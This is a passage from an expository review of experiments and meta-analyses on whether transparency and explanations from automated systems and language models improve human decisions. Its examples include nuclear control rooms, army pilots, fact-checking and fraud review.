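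However, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a student sees 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, and makes 75 right decisions by accepting 60 of the correct ones and rejecting 15 of the wrong ones. If high transparency leads the student to accept 66 correct recommendations and still reject 15 wrong ones, the total rises to 81. Underreliance has fallen, but the student still follows ten wrong recommendations.

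Students got better overall at telling good advice from bad. They were not simply agreeing with everything, which would have led them to reject fewer of the wrong recommendations. But the charts contained the evidence needed to catch the program's errors, and students apparently used them more to confirm its advice than to check it.

The same experiment tested whether people would make better use of the charts if they knew when to doubt the program's advice. Half the students also saw the advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. They accepted more advice when confidence was high. When it was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so there was no overall benefit. The charts were also no more useful when confidence was low.

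This may be because there were only two vehicles. Even when the advice had only a 60% chance of being right, the other vehicle was a worse choice unless the student had found a mistake. Low confidence was a reason to check the advice, but not to reject it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with an earlier experiment on aircraft icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could do well by rejecting all the low-confidence advice, and information about confidence did make them less likely to follow bad advice.

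### Less time, and a choice of display

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. High transparency improved accuracy overall but did not protect people from the effects of the shorter limit. It also did not change workload, so the small reduction found in the other experiment may not be reliable.

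People seem to examine the charts more closely when they expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and others in the same group, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program, but not from a highly reliable one. Users have little reason to check how a program reached its advice when it is nearly always right, even though its rare mistakes may be just as serious.

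Another remedy is to let people ask for the detail. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants chose the detailed display for 41% of missions, and chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult. Raising the penalty for a wrong decision did not make them choose it more often. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy.

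In those two experiments, the detailed display made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy, even when everyone had to use it. The lack of improvement is notable because the first experiment had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size the group had found before. Accuracy may not have improved because the two displays alternated at random, whereas students in the 2024 experiment had 100 missions in a row to get used to each one.

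When the researchers combined the results of all their experiments on this task, high transparency still improved accuracy, saved time, lowered workload and increased trust. This is the best evidence in this field that transparency need not require more effort, but it comes from one research group using one task, and most participants were students. In another of the group's experiments, transparency did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they did a second task at the same time.

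### Navigators and a ship that steers itself

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to work out what an automatic collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

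Navigators had better situation awareness when the system was more transparent, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. This delay matters if another ship is close, and a workload questionnaire alone would not have revealed it, because a person can spend extra seconds reading without finding the work any harder.

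Complex traffic lowered navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down, whichever display they had. The one exception was that navigators with more transparent displays still understood the system's reasoning well. This fits the second prediction, since complex traffic makes it harder for navigators to work out for themselves why a ship is turning.

The test itself probably accounts for part of the gain in awareness, because people whose display shows the system's reasons have an obvious advantage when researchers ask why it chose a course. The navigators only interpreted the system's actions and did not take over the ship, so the experiment can't show whether better awareness would have prevented a collision.

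The display may account for some of the benefit. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, then developed the display in workshops with five. The fraud analysts, by contrast, got ready-made explanations.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

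*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. If operators can't see that an interlock is active, they may waste time wondering why a pump won't start. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, with more detail on separate screens. In the second experiment, some crews also heard spoken messages about what had failed, and others were also told why.

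In the third experiment, a program ran the whole plant through a cold start-up while the operators watched, ready to step in. Two extra displays showed the program's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What was automated | Individual parts of the plant | The whole start-up procedure |
| Where the information appeared | Mostly beside the equipment | On separate displays |
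| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second when operators heard why equipment had failed | No difference |
| Performance | Faster responses, more problems detected | Fewer problems detected, fewer checks made |

In the first two experiments, transparency lowered workload and improved performance. In the third, operators with the extra displays noticed fewer deviations than operators without them, and they verified less. They did not report a higher workload, so the questionnaire did not reveal the problem.

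Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir suggest that the operators could not properly watch both the plant and the program, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Operators without those displays had to judge the program's progress from the plant's readings, which is more laborious but keeps them looking at the plant. People who could see the apartment-price formula made a similar mistake when they overlooked unusual apartments.

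The third experiment can't show which change was responsible, because the automation was more independent, the operators had a different job, and the information was on separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers should not assume transparency will help with programs that run a whole process, even though it helps with individual components. An experiment that put the same information beside the equipment during an automated start-up would help separate the explanations.

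### Army pilots with a panel they could do without

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, appears at first to be the strongest evidence that transparency raises workload. Its 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, they simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel.

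A program estimated the pilots' workload from the demands of their tasks. When the estimate passed a limit, the program either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand it over. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the limits and gave pilots some control over how the program made its decisions. In the other half, pilots had only the switches for automating each task.

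Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and made pilots worse at multitasking, but the averages in their report contradict much of this. They recommend hiding the panel by default.

| Average across sessions | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rated during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
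| Score on the warning lights (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Pilots' own ratings of workload were nearly identical with and without the panel. Only two measures in the workload analysis differed significantly, multitasking and the warning lights, and both were better with the panel. The mistake may come from the scoring, because the researchers put a minus sign in front of the performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. A change from −0.63 to −0.80 is therefore a fall in workload, but it is easy to misread as a rise.

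The results for awareness are mixed. With the panel, pilots understood less of the current situation but were much better at predicting what came next. Vogl and colleagues report that hiding the panel improved both, but their averages show an improvement only in understanding.

Control over the handovers made a clearer difference to pilots' understanding, which averaged 0.84 when they decided for themselves and 0.64 when the program switched tasks without asking. The panel lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.57 when the program was in charge, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 when the pilots were. That suggests information is more distracting when people can't act on it, but the study doesn't settle this, because the panel also improved pilots' predictions most when the program was in charge.

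### When the information saves effort

The best results came from displays that saved operators work. With the bar charts, students didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves, and with the nuclear displays, operators didn't have to work out whether a safeguard had blocked an action. A list of influential inputs saves a fraud analyst less work, because the analyst still has to decide whether each input is suspicious and then read the rest of the payment record.

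The two studies in the 2022 review that found a higher workload both gave people more to look at. In one, people supervised a simple robot on a track while it sent them messages about what it was doing. They rated their workload higher, mainly because of physical demand, which is odd. The researchers attributed this to the extra reading. Neither awareness nor performance improved. In the other study, people looked longer at a display about a robotic squad member when it contained more symbols. This may indicate effort, but people also look longer at useful things.

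The amount of information matters as well as its relevance. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the first five studies on the topic and found that showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes made it worse. In the one study that measured situation awareness, it improved when people saw the system's reasoning and predictions, but not when they also saw its uncertainty. Uncertainty is useful to someone who can investigate further or choose a safer option, but otherwise it may only give them more to interpret.

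It probably also helps if people can respond to what they see. In the review, the benefits were clearest when people judged proposals or could intervene, and least clear when they only watched. However, people who only watched had little to do, so researchers seldom measured their performance, which weakens this comparison.

Time pressure is harder to design around because operators have the least time to read an explanation in an emergency, when they may also most need to know what the system is doing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes software for autonomous ships that would estimate the operator's workload and the danger, then choose whether to show an overview, reasons, uncertainty, alternatives or instructions for taking over. The idea is sensible but depends on the software correctly judging what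 a busy operator needs. A display that keeps changing might also confuse operators.

People who review a failure afterwards can wait for an explanation. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe say that operators need to understand and predict the automation, while plant owners and regulators need to trace how and why a failure happened. The proposed ship software would keep a record of its explanations for this purpose, so an accident investigator could study reasons that would have taken up an operator's attention during the emergency.

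## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a paragraph about any prediction on request, whereas the designers of a control-room display choose in advance what it will show. In the invented example of a payment that scored 0.8, the amount contributed 0.15 to the score and the new recipient contributed 0.30. A language model might turn those numbers into "This is an unusually large payment to someone the customer has never paid before, a common pattern in fraud."

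That sentence is easier to read than a list of feature attributions, but it omits the sizes of the two contributions and adds a claim about fraud in general that was not part of the calculation. A designer could ask for a more forceful version without changing the score.

### Where the words come from

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent, useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

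The risk depends partly on how the text was made. If a language model rewrites SHAP values as prose, a reviewer can compare the prose with the values. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of such rewriting by Martens and colleagues. People found the prose more convincing than the SHAP values alone in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning better, but this did not affect whether they agreed with the model.

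If the language model also makes the prediction, there are no such values to compare. Marusich and colleagues prompted the model for a decision first and an explanation afterwards, so the wording of the explanation can't have contributed to the decision. The explanation might still describe the real reasons, but a reader can't tell whether it does.

### Asking for persuasion

Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations improve decisions, and whether more persuasive ones do harm. They recruited 320 people online. Half used census records to judge whether a person earned more than a threshold ($50,000 in 1994, adjusted for inflation). The other half used facts such as study time and absences to judge whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The language model, GPT-4o, was right about 72% to 76% of the time on the census cases and 67% to 69% on the student cases.

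Within each dataset, people saw the prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers used only cases where all three prompts had produced the same prediction, so the groups saw different text but the same advice. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

| What people saw | Followed the model, compared with prediction alone | Beat the model's accuracy |
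|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Neutral explanation | More often (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Persuasive explanation | Perhaps more often (p < 0.09) | 18 of 80 (23%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No clear difference | 19 of 80 (24%) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately, but the neutral text had the clearest effect on reliance. People may have found the extreme version unconvincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. In the four-condition experiment, fluent text did increase reliance, but more forceful text did not increase it further.

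People still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. For a model that is right in 70 cases out of 100, raising acceptance of right predictions by three percentage points and of wrong ones by seven would add 2.1 correct decisions and 2.1 mistakes, leaving accuracy unchanged. Raising both by five points would improve accuracy by two points, a gain that could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

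People also took much longer to respond after reading the extremely persuasive text, and their times varied a great deal. The extra time was probably greater than measured, because the explanations appeared word by word and timing started only after the last word, which left out the time people spent reading along.

The differences in how many people beat the model were not statistically significant. Each person had only 20 cases, so a single lucky answer could decide whether they beat it. It is too early to say that persuasive text stops people from improving on a model, though nothing in these results suggests that it helps.

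### The same pattern before language models

Researchers had seen this pattern earlier, with explanations produced by people or simpler software. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. In most earlier experiments the model was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people copy it would have looked helpful. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person.

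The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. On the beer reviews, this group was right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone. Accuracy was 88% when the words that had influenced the model were also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help.

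The logic questions are the closest precedent for language-model explanations. No software at the time could write a reasonable argument for an answer, so the researchers took short justifications from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers themselves. A language model can now write such arguments for any number of cases.

### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on that experiment, offer a reason for such disappointing results. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer.

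Their main example is a maze. A program reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. This check can confirm that the maze has a solution, but a line that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none.

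Even a poor model can help when people can check its answers. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a person who is 80% accurate alone can always tell when the model is right. The person accepts the model's correct answers and decides the other 90% of cases alone with 80% accuracy, which gives an overall accuracy of 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

A feature attribution rarely lets people check whether a model's answer is correct. Knowing that a model relied on the recipient being new to the customer doesn't establish whether the payment is fraudulent. A model can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one, so judging the reason is a poor substitute for judging the answer. Many outcomes are also inherently uncertain. No explanation can let anyone check today whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

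Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, including the 2021 fraud experiment and the one on apartment prices. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people check the model's answer, people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with just the prediction and the model's confidence, without the explanation.

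Fok and Weld found a striking pattern, but they classified the explanations after the results were known. One of their five successes, a trivia game, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues had listed the same experiment among those in which people using the model did not outperform the model alone. Requiring people with the model to outperform both the person alone and the model alone is also a demanding test, since an explanation can improve decisions without passing it.

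The maze example resembles a real experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which is another of the five successes. Fok and Weld cite it as evidence that an explanation can help just by making an answer easier to check, even if it does not show whether the answer is correct.

The census and student experiment also fits this pattern, because the written explanations rearranged facts that people could already see, and nobody could use them to look up a person's income. The radiologists who did better with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, however, could compare each step with the scan, though that advice was also right more often.

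Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation can be checked than that it is faithful. An unfaithful explanation that points to decisive evidence can still help an operator. It would not be enough for an auditor who wants to know how software actually decided to close an alert. The design for explained alert triage described earlier is meant to serve both operators and auditors.

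### Fact-checking with the documents at hand

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open and check the verdict against. The model was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

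One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which said that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills and that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A second group read an explanation of the model's certainty, which listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

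| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had hoped that explaining the uncertainty would reduce overreliance. Overreliance was lower with these explanations, but the difference could be due to chance, and some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

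People with a written explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, but they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the control group. The explanation may therefore have saved some reading without noticeably worsening their judgments. Their judgments could suffer if the explanation misrepresented the documents, since a reader who doesn't open them can't notice.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents let people evaluate the model successfully whatever explanation they saw. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment had no group without the documents. Convenience probably mattered too, since all but three participants opened at least one document, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on the links they were given to outside pages.

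Checking also depends on whether the documents are reliable. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics. They might therefore have trusted a false document that contained many statistics.

### Correcting what the model detected

A concept-based model first detects features that people can name, then calculates its prediction from those features alone. The list of features is therefore part of the calculation, unlike an explanation written afterwards, and users can check a prediction by correcting the list. If the model misses the stripes on a bird's chest, for example, a user can mark them as present and see whether the predicted species changes.

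Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. Some classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using features such as time pressure or a request to reply. Others told two species of sparrow apart by visible features such as a white throat. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight.

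| What people saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and detected features | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with features they could correct | 83% | 83% |

People who corrected the features did almost no better than people who only saw them. Neither group did significantly better overall on either task than people who saw only the prediction. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047).

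The paper is more positive about corrections because of the results for people who made them. About a third of those who could correct the features never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly higher than with the prediction alone (p = 0.049). People were also right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a feature and 79% of the others. Corrections made no difference on emails.

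These comparisons are weaker evidence than the table, because people chose whether to make corrections, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that more careful people should then have done better on the emails too. That is a fair point, but care may help more with checking a bird's markings than with judging whether an email sounds urgent.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 12 clinicians diagnosed skin conditions and 104 people played blackjack with help from concept-based models. Participants agreed with the models more, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The groups were small, and the skin study had no comparison group of clinicians who could not correct features.

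The results only partly support the checking argument. Features such as a bird's throat are easy to check, and people corrected the bird model mostly where it was wrong. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected features and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% on emails. But confirming that a bird has a white throat doesn't confirm its species, because the person still has to know which sparrow has one, or trust the model about it. Also, just seeing the features helped most clearly on the emails, where they were harder to verify.

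### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations that can be checked help only if people check them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general view of the model's competence. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements and makes people think.

In one study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated model suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make a first choice alone, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

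| | No model | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, model wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, people still did much worse than those who never saw its advice. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the model was right, so resisting good advice offset some of the gain from resisting bad advice.

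The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making a first choice works better than a 30-second wait. People found the forced designs more complex, though they did not rate the task as more difficult. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forcing had a larger benefit among people who enjoy effortful thinking, raising their share of fully correct answers on the model's mistakes from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

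*First Impressions* (2026) cites a later experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested showing people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. When people had to find the shortest path or correct spelling and grammar, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers in both tasks, and hiding part of the explanation may have made checking harder.

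Another objection is that forcing leaves the content of the explanation unchanged. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that these designs still explain only the machine's recommendation and give no help with the alternatives. Explaining the alternatives may not help, though. Accuracy did not improve significantly when Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for the model's second-ranked answer as well as its first.

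In some jobs, people cannot make a wholly independent first judgement. Someone investigating a money-laundering alert, for example, already knows that the customer has been flagged. The bank could still withhold a written explanation until the investigator had recorded a provisional decision, so that the investigator had a view of the customer to compare with the explanation. This would slow the review of every alert, including the many that turn out to be false.

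## What the pooled studies show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest effect of explanations, and some had only three or ten participants. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects that the individual experiments would miss. But its average can be misleadingly precise when the experiments have little in common.

### How a meta-analysis works

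Researchers measure success in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or days of error in estimating a fetus's age. To compare experiments, they convert each result to a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If one group averages 70% and another 75%, the effect size is 0.5. If individuals varied twice as much, the same five-point difference would give an effect size of 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The meta-analyses below use a version called Hedges' g, which corrects a tendency for small experiments to overstate the effect.

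The next step is to average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a small experiment finds an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger one finds no effect with a standard error of 0.10. Each weight is one divided by the squared standard error, so the weights are 25 and 100. The weighted average is 0.08, compared with a simple average of 0.20.

This calculation assumes that both experiments measure the same true effect, which is unlikely if one tests doctors and the other tests students. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary. It adds the estimated variance between experiments to each experiment's own variance, which makes the weights more equal. If the variance between these two experiments were 0.04, the weights would be 12.5 and 20, and the average would rise to 0.15.

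### Most of the gain comes from the prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose correctly on tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Prediction and explanation compared with | Participants | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
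| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

On a task where accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, seeing a prediction with an explanation would raise people's accuracy by about five points, but only about one of those points would come from the explanation. This split is rough because the two comparisons behind it draw on partly different studies.

Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were that researchers excluded participants after assigning them to groups, or did not describe how they had assigned them.

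| Risk of bias | Added effect of the explanation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

Without the four of the 33 studies that had a high risk of bias, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Because there are only four, one or two of them could account for much of the trend. The comparison with no support did not show this pattern.

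The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), so designers have no good evidence here for preferring one type to another. The added effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are too imprecise to establish that. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could harm performance or improve it by more than the 0.11 estimated for feature attributions.

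Haag also concludes that the value of explanations depends heavily on the setting. That is plausible, but the results are more consistent than this conclusion suggests. About half of the variation in the added effect was beyond what chance would produce, but that share fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results. The average hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the remaining experiments are compatible with roughly the same small benefit.

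Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found earlier, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that explained predictions improved performance, but they found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. Haag reports that their estimate of the added effect was similarly small, and attributes its lack of statistical significance to the analysis including only nine articles. The newer analysis therefore gives a more precise estimate, but it doesn't make explanations look much more useful.

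### When people and AI beat either alone

A more demanding test is whether people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did better with AI than without it (effect size 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23).

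The combination of people and AI beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same design and an equally accurate AI across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
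| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People gained 14 points on the hotel reviews with the AI's help, but they would have gained 18 by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, a risk score that is much more accurate than its operators will improve their decisions, but those decisions will still be less accurate than the score alone. An organisation may accept the lower accuracy for legal or ethical reasons, or because the operator knows about harms that the accuracy figure leaves out.

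Explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. This finding is weaker evidence than Haag's about what explanations add, because it compares experiments that included explanations with different experiments that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance.

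The same researchers now run a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the October 2026 release, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. Overall, people again did better with AI than alone (0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35).

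This time, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). AI systems that explain themselves may also give better answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation or establish a reversal of the earlier result. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning also got more accurate diagnoses from it. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about most of the risk scores used by banks and child-protection agencies.

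### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can't easily learn when to trust a model if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback.

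They then compared results with and without feedback, again measuring the combination against the better of people and AI alone.

| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Average (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The evidence that feedback made a difference is fairly strong. The data favoured statistical models that included an effect of feedback over those that did not by 21 to 1. The evidence that people with explanations and feedback outperformed both the AI alone and people alone is weaker, because the interval for their advantage includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn to tell good reasons from bad ones.

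This idea is promising but still needs a direct test. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. In the experiment on persuasive explanations, the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate, even though people learned the answer after each of 20 cases. Haag's meta-analysis can't resolve the question, because it left out studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with later ones.

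Even if the idea is right, some operators would find it hard to use. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback can prevent learning. Fraud analysts find out which payments they got wrong, though they did not during the experiments. But a money-laundering investigator seldom learns what the authorities concluded, and a child-protection team may have to wait two years to see whether the outcome the score predicted occurs.

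### An ideal decision-maker gains nothing

As Guo and colleagues proved, an ideal decision-maker who has the case data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Two cases that match in both will get the same explanation, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. If R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with given information, then

R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

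Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that does not, and, in this version, 0.5 for not ordering one. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 50%.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same score of 0.6, mainly because they all have a high level of some substance in their blood. The score is calibrated, so 60 have the disease. But 40 take a drug that can raise the level harmlessly. The doctor's records list the drug, but the model does not use it. Only ten of these 40 patients have the disease, compared with 50 of the other 60.

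| What the doctor does | Biopsies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Orders no biopsies | 0 | 50 |
| Follows the score for everyone | 100 | 60 |
| Checks half the patients for the drug | 80 | 65 |
| Checks everyone for the drug | 60 | 70 |

An ideal doctor scores 70 points, 50 from the biopsies and 20 from the 40 patients who don't have one. Suppose the screen now adds that the blood test contributed most to the risk score. The ideal doctor still scores 70, because the message is the same for all 100 patients and the doctor already knew that the drug mattered.

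The proof assumes that the person can see everything the model used, so it doesn't cover an explanation that reveals a new fact, such as an old hospital admission missing from the doctor's records. Guo and colleagues also prove that the prediction itself is useless to an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's inputs, yet predictions clearly help real people. The proof therefore can't by itself show that explanations will fail in practice. But in Haag's second comparison, the prediction could already make up for the human shortcomings that an explanation would have to correct.

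### How an explanation can still help

One such shortcoming is limited attention. A doctor who has time to check only a random half of the patients for the drug scores 65. If the explanation points to the blood test and saves the doctor enough reading time to check everyone, the score rises to 70. But the explanation also takes time to read, and if it slows the doctor so much that only 30 patients get checked, the score falls to 63. This is why the fraud analysts' extra seconds per payment matter, even when the explanation is sound.

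An explanation can also help people combine the score with facts the model lacks. A doctor might have plenty of time and know about the drug, but not realise that the score depends on the blood test. This doctor follows the score for every patient and gets 60 points. Learning what drove the score would give the doctor a reason to check the patient's medicines, which could raise the result to 70.

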